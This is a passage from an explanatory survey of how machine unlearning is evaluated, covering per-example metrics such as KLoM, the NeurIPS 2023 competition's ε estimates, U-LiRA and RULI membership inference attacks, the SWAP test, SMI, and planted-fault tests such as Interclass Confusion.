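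*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* also measures the KL divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities on the forget set, which detects both problems. However, two models retrained with different random seeds would also disagree somewhat, so comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model can't separate this ordinary variation from a trace of the forgotten data.

### Why the distance between weights misleads

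Some researchers have instead measured the distance between the weights of the unlearned and retrained models. These distances are hard to interpret because weights vary with the random seed and because, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out, the neurons in a layer have no fixed order.

Two networks can behave identically and still be far apart in their weights. For example, suppose a network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Neuron A has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 5, and neuron B has −1 and 3. Swapping the two neurons changes the list of weights from (2, −1, 5, 3) to (−1, 2, 3, 5). The distance between these lists is √26, or about 5.1, but the output for every input stays the same. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! equivalent orders.

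The formal definition requires comparing the whole distribution of unlearned weights with that of retrained weights. These distributions have millions of dimensions, so no practical number of models would be enough to estimate them.

Evaluators therefore usually compare outputs. If the weights satisfy (ε, δ)-unlearning, so does anything computed from them, including the outputs. A large difference in outputs thus shows that ε is large, but similar outputs do not prove that ε is small.

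### KLoM: many models, one example at a time

In *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues compare the outputs of many models on one example at a time, using the KL divergence of margins (KLoM). The margin measures how strongly a network favours the correct class over the others. A common form is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. This margin is 0 at p = 50%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, so it separates levels of confidence that are almost equal when written as percentages.

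The calculation for one photograph runs as follows:

1. Train 100 original models with different random seeds and apply the unlearning method to each.
2. Train 100 retrained models.
3. Record each model's margin on the photograph.
4. Sort the margins into bins, giving one histogram for the unlearned models and one for the retrained models.
5. Compute the KL divergence between the histograms.

If r_i is the share of retrained models in bin i and u_i the share of unlearned models, the score is

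KLoM = Σ r_i · ln(r_i / u_i)

It is zero when the histograms match. Here is an invented example with three bins and 100 models of each kind:

| Margin on the photograph | Retrained | Unlearned | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (wrong or unsure) | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 0 to 4 | 60 | 50 | 9 |
| Above 4 (very confident) | 20 | 40 | 90 |

For the unlearned models,

0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.11

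The same sum for the original models gives 1.44. Unlearning removed most of the excess confidence on this photograph, but the unlearned models are still very confident twice as often as they should be. Georgiev and colleagues use 20 bins, and in their implementation the score cannot go much above 12.

Each photograph is scored separately, so one that a method forgot too thoroughly can't offset one that it failed to forget. Georgiev and colleagues report the 95th percentile, the score that 95% of the photographs in a set do not exceed. In a forget set of 100, this is roughly the fifth-worst score. It is much stricter than an average, but a method could still fail badly on 25 photographs in a forget set of 500 without affecting it.

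The KLoM score is computed on forgotten, retained and unseen photographs. A method that made the network guess at random would treat forgotten and unseen photographs alike, so it could pass a membership inference attack. But it would fail KLoM on all three sets, because retrained models do not guess at random.

Georgiev and colleagues tested three earlier methods (gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retain set and SCRUB) on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. Their nine CIFAR-10 forget sets ranged from 10 to 500 images. Some were random, and others consisted of similar images, such as dogs facing the same way. They tuned each method separately for each forget set and reported its best scores. Even so, these methods often did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged.

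Georgiev and colleagues' own method, Datamodel Matching, came close to full retraining. It predicts the outputs a retrained model would give, then fine-tunes the network to reproduce them. The fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the time of retraining, but to make the predictions, they first trained 20,000 models on random halves of the data. They leave this training out of the reported compute because one set of predictors can serve many deletion requests. They also found that 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning, but for a developer with a single request, even 1,000 training runs take far more compute than one retraining.

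In *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025), Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, again with 100 models of each kind. The original models were close to retrained ones on unseen images and far from them on the forget set, so unlearning only needed to change their outputs on the forget set. Gradient ascent, with or without descent on the retain set, usually either left the network almost unchanged or broke it.

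The exceptions depended on the forget set. No run showed any sign of unlearning images that had an unusually strong influence on the network. For another group of similar images, which made up 0.2% of the training data, some runs that combined ascent and descent brought the network closer to a retrained one without breaking it, but they took about 25% as much computation as retraining. Some runs of plain gradient ascent seemed to succeed when there were only 10 random images to forget.

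Mavrothalassitis and colleagues warn against taking these successes at face value. When the forget set is small and an evaluator tries enough combinations of learning rate and stopping point, some run will probably come close to the target by luck. Picking that run by its KLoM score relies on 100 retrained models, which a developer handling a real deletion request would not have. Evaluators should fix the settings before the final measurement, or at least choose them with a different measure.

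KLoM scores are also less reliable when they are computed from few models. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) used only 10 models and 10 bins to test whether a training technique that favours flat minima of the loss helps NegGrad. The technique lowered the average score from 0.0973 to 0.0827. With so few models, chance alone can produce a score of about this size, even if the retrained and unlearned models follow the same distribution. For example, if both kinds of model are equally likely to fall into either of two bins, the 10 retrained models might split 5–5 and the 10 unlearned ones 7–3, which gives a score of 0.087. A difference of that size is common with 10 models. Averaging over many images may make the comparison between two methods more reliable, but scores this small, from so few models, are weak evidence of how far either method is from retraining.

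### How the NeurIPS competition estimated ε

The organisers of the 2023 NeurIPS competition also compared many models on one photograph at a time, but they estimated ε itself. To do so, they tested whether a rule could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one by its output on a forgotten photograph.

For each forgotten photograph, the organisers collected the outputs of 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models and converted them to the same logarithmic scale as the margin above. They then tried many rules for guessing which kind of model produced an output. Some rules used one threshold, such as guessing "unlearned" whenever the output is above 3. Others used two thresholds and assigned every output between them to one kind of model. Two thresholds were needed because unlearned and retrained outputs sometimes have a similar average but a different spread, in which case a single threshold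 can't separate them well.

Each rule makes two kinds of error. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that it labels as retrained, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that it labels as unlearned. Both follow from the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning. Let R be the set of outputs that the rule labels as retrained. A share 1 − FNR of retrained models falls in R, and so does a share FPR of unlearned models. The first inequality in the definition then says

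1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

and therefore ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR). Applying the second inequality to the outputs outside R gives the same bound with the two error rates exchanged. The estimate is the larger of the two:

ε = max{ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) }

Suppose δ is 0 and the best rule for one photograph has an FPR of 0.05 and an FNR of 0.30. The two terms are ln(0.95/0.30) = 1.15 and ln(0.70/0.05) = 2.64, and ε is the larger one, about 2.64. That term compares the 70% of retrained models that fall in R with the 5% of unlearned ones that do, a ratio of 14 (about e^2.64). For another photograph, the best rule has both rates at 0.45, hardly better than a coin flip, so ε is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

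The organisers kept the rule with the largest ε for each photograph, since a weak attack that fails proves little. They then converted ε to points. Their rules, *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023), divide the range from 0 to 6.5 into 13 bins of width 0.5 and give a photograph in bin n a score of 2/2^n:

| FPR | FNR | ε | Bin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1 (0 to 0.5) | 1 |
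| 0.05 | 0.30 | 2.64 | 6 (2.5 to 3) | 1/32 |

The 2023 rules and the text of Triantafillou and colleagues' 2024 report both number the bins from 1, so a well-forgotten photograph earns one point. The report's formula numbers them from 0, which would double every score.

The forgetting score is the average over the forget set. If half the photographs were like the first row and half like the second, it would be 0.52. The final score multiplies the forgetting score by two ratios: the unlearned models' accuracy on the retain set divided by the retrained models', and the same ratio for test accuracy, so a method that forgets well but makes the network less accurate loses points.

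Because the points halve with each bin, photographs that the network forgot well dominate the average. A method gets 0.5 if every photograph falls in the second bin, but also if it forgets half of them almost perfectly and leaves the other half completely exposed. The organisers considered scoring each method by its worst photograph, but feared that this would be too pessimistic and would make many methods look the same. Using the average makes sense for ranking entries, but it makes the score a poor guide to any one person's risk.

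The estimates are also noisy when ε is large. With 512 models, an error rate of 1/512 means one mistake. A second mistake can lower ε by ln 2, or about 0.69, which moves the photograph by one or two bins. The organisers discarded any rule with exactly one error rate of zero, as a likely result of too few samples, and set ε to infinity when both rates were zero.

The estimated ε could be too low, because a better rule than any the organisers tried might separate the models more accurately. But the organisers also chose each threshold on the same models they used to measure its error rates, which overstates the attack's accuracy and pushes the estimate up. When Triantafillou and colleagues later measured the error rates on fresh models, the forgetting scores rose slightly and the ranking of methods stayed the same.

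### What the competition found

The competition ran on Kaggle from September to November 2023 and drew 1,121 teams. The age classifier was a ResNet-18. The forget set was about 2% of the training photographs, and nobody appeared in both the forget set and the retain set. Entrants submitted code without seeing the photographs, the models or the rules of the attack, which made it harder to tailor a method to the test. They could see their scores on a public leaderboard, but the organisers decided the final ranking on a fresh split of the data.

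To save computation, the organisers ran each entry 512 times from a single original model. The formal definition requires a new original model each time, because the result of unlearning may depend on where it starts. In the 2024 report, they repeated the evaluation as the definition requires for seven of the top eight entries, with 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models in each of up to 20 experiments. Using a single original model had underestimated the score of Fanchuan, which adds no random noise and so produced too narrow a range of models from that one start. The other shortcuts they tried, such as reusing one set of trained models across all the experiments, gave similar scores and kept the ranking stable.

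Several of the top entries beat all five published methods in the comparison (NegGrad+, SCRUB, random relabelling, SalUn and ℓ1-sparse) on both the forgetting score and the final score. Sebastian had the best forgetting score but also the largest penalty for reduced accuracy. SCRUB had high accuracy but a low forgetting score.

The comparison favours the entries because their designers had spent weeks improving them on this score. Triantafillou and colleagues tried to compensate by tuning the published methods on the final score too, trying up to 27 combinations of settings for each. That was more tuning than a developer could normally do, but the published methods had still been designed for other measures. The result is good evidence of progress on this score, but weaker evidence of progress on unlearning in general.

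The competition also showed that the accuracy gap on the forget set is a poor guide to ε. Fine-tuning did badly on both measures. It was right on 93.6% of the forgotten faces, compared with 85.6% for retrained models. But among the other methods, several with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores. A developer who chose between them by forget accuracy could easily pick one whose outputs are much more distinguishable from a retrained model's.

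Triantafillou and colleagues also tried a simple membership inference attack that looks for differences in loss between forgotten and test photographs. The entries ranked differently under this attack than under the forgetting score, where Sebastian was clearly ahead. But the results varied so much between models that the team drew no firm conclusion about how the two measures relate.

The ε values of single photographs varied widely under every method. Some photographs were hard for all twelve methods, with values near 6, the highest the test could measure. Others were easy for almost all of them. The photographs that were hardest for Sebastian and Forget, the two entries with the best forgetting scores, were largely different. Forget left very few photographs with an ε above 4, fewer than some other leading entries. It might be the better choice for a developer who cares most about the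 worst cases, even though Sebastian has the higher average.

To see whether the methods work outside the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues tested them on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. They cut it to the size of the face dataset and again kept each writer's characters together. The forget set had 467 images. They ran each method first with the settings that had worked on faces, then again after a light search around those settings.

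Some of the top entries still beat the published methods, but others did not. With unchanged settings, Sebastian was by far the best. Random relabelling, one of the oldest methods, overtook several competition entries after light tuning, but tuning found no good settings for Fanchuan. Seif lost part of its design in the move because its class weighting was written specifically for the ten age groups.

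Triantafillou and colleagues caution that more tuning might change these rankings. But a developer can't tune a method on ε without retraining hundreds of models, so a method that needs new settings for every dataset is hard to use even if good settings exist. The experiments also cover only two datasets, one network architecture and one training procedure.

### Later evaluations

Several later evaluations kept parts of this framework but not its ε score. Georgiev and colleagues also compare many unlearned and retrained models on single examples, but they use the KL divergence because it is easier to estimate than ε. They add that the Rényi divergence, a related measure, would also have been practical and converts directly into an (ε, δ) bound.

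KLoM and ε can disagree sharply. In the three-bin example above, KLoM is 0.11, and the best rule gives an ε of 0.69. Suppose that for another photograph, 5% of unlearned models give a certain output, compared with only 0.2% of retrained ones, and that the models otherwise behave alike. This output is 25 times as common among unlearned models, so ε is at least 3.2, but KLoM is only 0.04. KLoM averages over the whole distribution, so a rare output barely changes it, even one that shows the model was unlearned rather than retrained. ε depends on the most revealing output. KLoM is therefore steadier with 100 models, but ε is closer to what matters to someone whose photograph might be exposed.

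Much of the field still uses tests that need less compute. Mirlach and colleagues cite the competition's findings on the conflict between forgetting and accuracy, but they rank methods by the average gap over three runs. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* reports accuracy differences from a retrained model, a membership inference score and the KL divergence on the forget set. Researchers probably choose these tests mainly to save compute. Running the competition's full test ten times, as in the comparison with published methods, requires 10,240 original and 10,240 retrained models for a single forget set.

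## Can an attacker still tell that a forgotten example was used?

The NeurIPS competition tested each forgotten photograph separately, which required thousands of models. Most papers use an attack that needs less computation because it applies one rule to every photograph. Grimes, Abidi and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Gone but Not Forgotten* and found that the most common attack was a logistic regression that predicts from an example's loss whether it belongs to the forget set.

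In Kurmanji and colleagues' version, which is typical, the evaluator fits a classifier to the unlearned model's losses on half of the forgotten photographs and an equal number of unseen ones, then measures its accuracy on the other half of each set. This is a population attack because it learns one rule for all the photographs, whereas a per-example attack learns a separate rule for each.

The extra work helps because some photographs are much harder to classify than others. Almost any age classifier will be confident about a sharp portrait of a typical 45-year-old, even if it never trained on that portrait. It will be unsure about a blurred face unless it has memorised that image. A population attack treats a confidence of 62% the same way for both photographs, even though it is low for the sharp portrait and high enough for the blurred one to suggest memorisation.

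### How U-LiRA works

Carlini and colleagues built a per-example attack called LiRA (likelihood ratio attack) for ordinary models. It compares the model under test with shadow models, some trained with the example and some without it. After unlearning, the first group is the wrong comparison, because the model under test has changed since it trained on the example. Hayes and colleagues therefore also run the unlearning method on the shadow models. Their attack, U-LiRA, examines one photograph as follows:

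1. Train a shadow model on data that include the photograph, then unlearn it with the method under test. Record its margin on the photograph, the measure of confidence that KLoM also uses.
2. Train another shadow model on the same data without the photograph, and record its margin.
3. Repeat both steps many times with fresh samples of data.
4. Fit a Gaussian (a bell curve) to each of the two lists of margins.
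5. Record the margin o of the model under test and compare the heights of the two curves at o.

If μ_u and σ_u² are the mean and variance for the models that unlearned the photograph, and μ_n and σ_n² those for the models that never saw it, the probability that the photograph was forgotten rather than never seen is

P = N(o; μ_u, σ_u²) / [N(o; μ_u, σ_u²) + N(o; μ_n, σ_n²)]

where N is the height of the Gaussian at o. The attack answers "forgotten" if P is above one half.

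In this invented example, the models that unlearned the sharp portrait have a mean margin of 4 and a variance of 1, and the models that never saw it have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. For the blurred face, the mean is 0 for the models that unlearned it and −2 for the models that never saw it, and both variances are 1.

| Photograph | Margin of the tested model | Height if forgotten | Height if never seen | P |
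|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 3.5 (97% confidence) | 0.352 | 0.151 | 70% |
| Sharp | 0.5 (62% confidence) | 0.0009 | 0.151 | 0.6% |
| Blurred | 0.5 (62% confidence) | 0.352 | 0.018 | 95% |

The same output, 0.5, points to opposite answers for the two photographs. Higher confidence doesn't always mean "forgotten" either. At a margin of 8 on the sharp portrait, "never seen" is about 17 times as likely as "forgotten", because models that unlearned the portrait rarely produce margins that far from 4.

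If both fitted curves were exact, no rule based on this output could do better. *WARP* (2025) calls U-LiRA an adaptive attack because its shadow models use the same unlearning method and settings as the model being tested.

### What U-LiRA found on CIFAR-10

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set. They ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per network, producing 10,240 unlearned models per method. Each forget set contained 200 random images from one class, which was the hardest setting for attackers in earlier work by Kurmanji and colleagues. They used half of the unlearned models as shadow models and half as targets. For each image, 128 shadow models had unlearned it, and 128 others had never trained on it but had unlearned other images.

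The setup of the comparison favored the unlearning methods and the population attack. Hayes and colleagues tuned each method and discarded runs that failed the method's own success criteria. Their baseline was the strongest population attack they tried, from Kurmanji and colleagues. This attack also learned its rule from the model it was attacking, while U-LiRA had to rely on shadow models.

Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 85% of the time. After SCRUB or ℓ1-sparse, the two methods that did best, the accuracy of the usual population attack fell below 60%, but that of U-LiRA stayed above 70%. Measured as an advantage over guessing, the leak was two to three times as large under U-LiRA as under the population attack. The two attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so the population attack, which needs less compute, may be good enough for choosing between methods,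 but it is a poor measure of how much any of them leaks.

The average again hides differences between images. Hayes and colleagues computed each image's membership probability before and after unlearning and averaged the change over 100 models. Most methods lowered the probability for most forgotten images, but every method raised it for some. CF-k changed it little for most images at the value of k they chose. Whether an attack succeeds on an image also depends on chance. In a test of one forgotten image, 100 models unlearned with SCRUB differed only in the order in which they processed the data. U-LiRA wrongly labelled the image as never seen in ten of the models and labelled it correctly in the other 90.

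Unlearning also weakened the privacy of examples that were not being forgotten. NegGrad+ made nearly 70% of the retained images easier to identify as training data, and SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse did so for more than half. These figures count any increase, however small. This is probably because these methods train further on the retain set, so the network fits it more closely. Hayes and colleagues suggest doing this extra training with differential privacy. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) also found breaches of retained examples' privacy in models trained without differential privacy. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with a method called SFTC, though it used a population attack.

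Later tests of U-LiRA support the same conclusion. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) compared it with an aggregate attack in 54 combinations of method and setting on each of three datasets. The aggregate attack detected less leakage than U-LiRA in 48 of the 54 on CIFAR-10, 48 on the RTI dataset and 53 on CIFAR-100. The largest exception was a case on RTI where U-LiRA was at chance and the aggregate attack scored 68.6. When the forget set was a collection of individual CIFAR-10 images, U-LiRA did not separate any method from the original model. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny used U-LiRA on networks that had unlearned a whole class and measured accuracies from 68% to 98%, depending on the method, with only three shadow models of each kind.

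### A language model, and an attempt to beat the attack

Hayes and colleagues also fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary prompt-response pairs and 300 pairs they had written or generated themselves. Of the 300, 100 were random strings, 100 revealed private details such as a person's salary, and 100 gave false answers. The fine-tuned model could reproduce all 300. The researchers then made it unlearn one group of 100 at a time, either by gradient ascent or by further training on the retained data. They used ten shadow models of each kind to set the rules for the attack.

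U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at around 80% or higher for the private details and the false answers, while the population attack again made forgetting look much better. For the random strings, U-LiRA's accuracy dropped sharply after two epochs of unlearning, when their losses overlapped with those from models that had never trained on them. With more unlearning, the losses rose above those of the never-trained models, and U-LiRA's accuracy reached 100%.

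This suggests that unlearning should stop at the right moment for each example. Hayes and colleagues tried this on the random strings. For each string, they first computed the average log probability that models trained without it gave it. At each step of gradient ascent, they left out every string that had already fallen below its average, and they stopped once they had left out more than half. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. Many strings' log probabilities kept falling after the strings had left the batch, probably because the network was learning to give any random string a high loss.

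Even this attempt relied on models that had never trained on the strings, and a developer would not have such models. Hayes and colleagues argue that approximate unlearning needs extreme precision, but they do not conclude that it is impossible.

### RULI: separate questions and harder examples

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argued that even U-LiRA understates how well an attacker can tell that a forgotten example was used. Their framework, RULI, changes both the comparison and the choice of examples.

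It separates two questions that earlier tests had tended to merge. The privacy question is whether someone who sees only the unlearned model can tell a forgotten example from an unseen one. The efficacy question is whether the model's output on a forgotten example differs from what a retrained model would give. For an output o, RULI computes

Λ = p(o | unlearned) / p(o | held out) for privacy

Ψ = p(o | unlearned) / p(o | retrained) for efficacy

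"Held out" refers to models that never trained on the example but went through unlearning for other examples. A network that guesses at random would do well on privacy and badly on efficacy.

Naderloui and colleagues criticise U-LiRA for using retrained models where it should use held-out ones. The published algorithm does this, but in Hayes and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the models that had never seen a given image had unlearned other images, so the figures above 70% do measure privacy in RULI's sense. The PaLM 2 experiment compared unlearned models with models that had never gone through unlearning, so its figures are closer to measuring efficacy. RULI also replaces the Gaussians with kernel density estimates, which are smooth curves that can take any shape.

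To choose harder examples, Naderloui and colleagues ran LiRA on a CIFAR-10 network before unlearning. Only 627 of its 25,000 training images, or 2.5%, were memorised strongly enough for the attack to identify them with almost no false alarms. Because a random forget set contains few of these vulnerable images, RULI builds a forget set that mixes them with ordinary ones and attacks only the vulnerable ones.

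These results come from single runs on CIFAR-10 with 90 shadow models. "Caught" is the share of forgotten images that the attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of unseen images, so guessing would catch 1%. GA+ is gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning on the retain set.

| Method | Random images: accuracy | Random images: caught | Vulnerable images: accuracy | Vulnerable images: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
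| ℓ1-sparse | 48.0% | 1.0% | 53.4% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 51.8% | 3.0% | 68.3% | 8.5% |
| GA+ | 54.8% | 7.0% | 68.5% | 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 52.8% | 4.0% | 72.4% | 18.5% |

Three of the four methods leave the most exposed people much less protected than tests on random images suggest. A developer who ran only those tests would conclude that all four methods were nearly private. GA+ and SCRUB have almost the same accuracy gap to a retrained model on the mixed forget set (7.8 and 7.5 points), but the attacker identifies more than twice as many forgotten images after GA+ as after SCRUB.

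The choice of images accounts for most of RULI's gain over U-LiRA. In a comparison averaged over ten runs, U-LiRA identified 1.1% of the images unlearned with SCRUB when they were drawn at random from one class, and 8.6% when they were vulnerable. RULI's test identified 1.7% and 11.8%, respectively. For ℓ1-sparse, U-LiRA was slightly stronger than RULI's test on vulnerable images.

Naderloui and colleagues' own implementation of U-LiRA was only 53.8% accurate against SCRUB on random images from one class, whereas Hayes and colleagues had measured over 70%. Hayes and colleagues' networks classified 73% of test images correctly, compared with about 91% for Naderloui and colleagues' retrained networks. A network that generalises badly usually leaks more about its training data, which probably explains part of the difference in attack accuracy. The number of shadow models and the tuning also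 differed. The 70% figure is therefore not a general estimate of how much SCRUB leaks, although both studies found larger leaks than the usual attack detects.

On the mixed forget set, ℓ1-sparse did better than SCRUB on privacy but worse on efficacy. Its forgotten images were harder to identify, but its behaviour was further from a retrained model's. The attack on ℓ1-sparse was 54.4% accurate for privacy and 81.1% for efficacy, compared with 65.5% and 67.4% for SCRUB.

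Part of the explanation is that unlearning also damages memorised images that should have stayed. Retrained networks classified 96% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images in the retain set correctly. After unlearning, accuracy on these images averaged 65% across the four methods and was only 45% for ℓ1-sparse. The loss hardly shows in the usual measure, overall retain accuracy, which was still above 94% for every method.

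Vulnerable images were generally more exposed when forgotten together with ordinary ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging the gradient over a batch makes the update too weak for the images that need it most. When they grouped the forget set into batches by how strongly the network had memorised each image, the share that the attack identified after SCRUB fell to 3%. But measuring memorisation usually requires training many models.

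Vulnerable images made up about 55% of the forget set in the main test, which is unrealistic. When they made up 5%, RULI still caught 8.7% of them after SCRUB. RULI also worked on other kinds of network. On a vision transformer, it caught 10.9% of vulnerable images after SCRUB, compared with 1% for a population attack. On small language models, it caught up to 54% of forgotten seven-token sequences.

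### A score on which retraining is always perfect

Another problem with attack scores is that a retrained model may not score exactly 50%. If the forget set contains sharper photographs than the test set, an attack can tell the two apart without any information about membership. An unlearning method might then score closer to 50% than retraining does. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, removed this bias with an idea from cryptography, where researchers define security as a game between a challenger and an adversary.

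The challenger splits a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size. It trains on the first two and unlearns the forget set. The adversary then receives examples from either the forget set or the test set and must guess which. Its advantage is again the gap between its two rates of answering "forgotten", here averaged over every possible split before taking the absolute value. The Unlearning Quality is

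Q = 1 − (the largest advantage of any efficient adversary)

Each example appears in the forget set as often as in the test set, so a bias towards sharp photographs cancels out. Tu and colleagues proved that retraining always scores exactly 1.

Testing every possible split of the data is impractical, so the SWAP test uses two, exchanging the forget and test sets between them. For example, an attack might answer "forgotten" for 70% of set A and 50% of set B whatever the model. Against a retrained model, its advantage is +20 points when A is the forget set and −20 points when B is. The average is zero, as it should be for a retrained model. With two random splits that overlap, the advantages need not cancel, and an adversary can reach the maximum advantage even against retraining.

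The score also connects to certified unlearning. If a method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning for every split, then

Q ≥ (4 − 4δ)/(e^ε + 1) − 1

With δ = 0, an ε of 0.1 guarantees a score of at least 0.90. This guaranteed minimum falls quickly as ε grows and reaches zero at an ε of about 1.1, above which there is no useful guarantee.

Tu and colleagues tested ResNet models on CIFAR-10 with forget sets of 10% of the training data, using four population attacks and taking the strongest. Retraining had a Q score of 0.993, SSD 0.888, Fisher forgetting 0.709, SalUn 0.689 and gradient ascent 0.628. The original model, before any forgetting, scored 0.587. They acknowledge that its score is this high partly because the available attacks are not good enough. Their design fixes the upper end of the scale but not the lower end, so SSD's high score might mean that it forgets well or that these attacks are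 poor at detecting what it leaves behind. A stronger attack in the same game could lower that score. Q is also an average over examples, so it can hide a few badly exposed people.

### SMI: measuring forgetting without an attack

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, object to any use of failed attacks as evidence of forgetting. A conventional attack learns to separate training examples from unseen ones. Forgotten examples may resemble neither, because unlearning changes the network in ways that ordinary training would not. The attack may then label them "unseen" only because they don't look like training examples. Sun and colleagues derive a bound on the attack's error that includes an extra term for this mismatch, and training the attack on more data doesn't shrink that term.

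The objection is strong against population attacks that learn from ordinary members and non-members. It is weaker against U-LiRA and RULI, which also apply unlearning to their shadow models and so learn what forgotten examples look like.

As an alternative, SMI (Statistical Membership Inference) looks at the forget set as a whole. It takes the network's features, such as the activations inside it, and models their distribution on the forget set as a mixture:

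F_u ≈ (1 − ρ)F_m + ρF_n

where F_m is the distribution on training examples, F_n the distribution on unseen ones, and ρ the estimated degree of forgetting. If a single feature averages 10 on training images, 4 on unseen images and 5.2 on forgotten ones, then ρ is 0.8, since 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. SMI fits the covariances of many features at once, and a variant called SMI-M compares the distributions through a kernel, a measure of similarity between examples.

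Neither needs shadow models. An SMI-M audit took about four seconds in one test, while training a single shadow model took 41 minutes. Across eight combinations of network, dataset and forget-set size, SMI-M gave these estimates:

| Model | Estimated forgetting |
|---|---|
| Retrained | 90–94% |
| SCRUB | 62–78% |
| Fine-tuning | 55–69% |
| Fisher forgetting | 33–45% |

The ranking is plausible, and the gap between SCRUB and retraining is large. But retrained models should score 100%, so the scores are off by 6 to 10 points even in this ideal case. In several settings, Sun and colleagues tested whether RULI and other attacks recognised that a retrained model had fully forgotten the data, and SMI-M came closest to 100%. They did not include U-LiRA in the comparison.

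SMI's model also fits poorly with the argument for using it. If forgotten examples resemble neither training examples nor unseen ones, a mixture of the two can't describe them well. Sun and colleagues accept that the assumption sometimes fails, and they found that someone who faked unlearning with adversarial examples could push the estimate far outside its range. They recommend using at least 20 forgotten examples per class. SMI can therefore check a large deletion with little computation, but it can't determine whether one person's photograph is still detectable.

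### Does the attacker know too much?

U-LiRA's attacker knows the training procedure, the unlearning method and its settings, and has similar data and enough computing power to train many networks. Few outsiders could run this attack. By Grimes and colleagues' count, an earlier version took more than 2.5 million unlearning runs to test a single method. Hayes and colleagues concede that such an attack may be unrealistic in most settings.

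They reply that privacy is generally a worst-case property. A method that is safe only while attackers lack knowledge or money has not removed the data. Grimes and colleagues add that people without a strict guarantee will care mainly about the worst outcome for themselves, not about the average person. This worst-case argument is a good one when a developer claims to have removed someone's influence. The developer also has all the knowledge that U-LiRA needs, and so can run it as a test even if no outsider could. But the argument doesn't show how likely a real attack is, and a U-LiRA accuracy of 70% doesn't mean that outsiders will identify people at that rate.

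A real attacker might also have saved the network's outputs from before a deletion, which U-LiRA doesn't use. Comparing them with the later outputs may indicate whose data was deleted. In Grimes and colleagues' early tests, only some methods resisted this attack better than retraining did, but none leaked more than the original model.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that unlearned models differ from models that never saw the data, but a failed one shows only that this attacker found no difference using these outputs and examples.

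Hayes and colleagues showed that U-LiRA can miss a forgotten example's influence because it fits Gaussians to the margins. They constructed a case in which the forgotten example's margins form two separate peaks, while the margins from models that never saw it form one peak with nearly the same mean and variance. The two fitted Gaussians almost coincided, and the attack was only about 58% accurate. Replacing the Gaussians with kernel density estimates raised accuracy on the same data to nearly 80%. For a real CIFAR-10 image with skewed margins, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. An unlearning method could therefore pass the test by changing the shape of the output distribution without removing the example's influence.

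Attacks that use less compute fail more often. When the full LiRA attack takes too much compute, Grimes and colleagues recommend an offline version that needs only one unlearning run, though they acknowledge it is weaker. They also found that unlearning methods that withstood the basic logistic regression attack did not always withstand stronger ones.

An evaluator can check that an attack works before relying on its failure, by running it on the original model. If the attack can hardly identify the forget set there, a score near 50% after unlearning is almost no evidence of removal. The check should use the examples that the network memorised most strongly, because an attack that succeeds on them before unlearning and fails afterwards is better evidence of removal than one tested on examples that were hard to identify from the start.

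## Does unlearning undo the harm done by bad training data?

An evaluator can make traces easier to find by planting the data to be forgotten. A membership inference attack has to detect whatever trace a photograph left, and may test for the wrong one. If the evaluator instead adds training examples that teach the network a particular fault, the trace is known in advance. For example, the evaluator could label every photograph of a person in a red hat "over 70", train the age classifier, unlearn those photographs, and then test the classifier on photographs of new people in red hats. If it still predicts "over 70" much more often than a retrained model would, the unlearning failed.

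The test also matches a practical use of unlearning. Developers sometimes discover after training that annotators mislabelled some of the data or that an attacker tampered with it. They then want to undo the damage, which may have nothing to do with privacy.

In 2022, Goel and colleagues also argued that planting bad data gives a fairer test of unlearning than comparison with a retrained model. A network with random weights contains nothing from the forget set, yet it would fail that comparison. Training on the retain set alone, by contrast, should not produce a planted fault, whatever the training procedure. They proved that two networks can have almost the same weights and test error but differ greatly in fairness and in robustness to adversarial examples, so closeness on the usual measures doesn't rule out a hidden fault.

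### Swapping the labels of two classes

Goel and colleagues' Interclass Confusion test plants a simple fault:

1. Choose two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and swap the labels on some training images of each.
2. Train the original model on the whole dataset, including the swapped images.
3. Run the unlearning method with the swapped images as the forget set.
4. Count how often the unlearned model confuses the two classes, both on the swapped images and on new ones.

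A network that confuses the two classes on the images with swapped labels still remembers those labels. If it confuses the classes on new images, it learned a false rule from the swapped labels, which a membership inference attack would not detect. The count includes only mistakes between the two classes. A network that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, but it mistakes a cat for a dog only 10% of the time.

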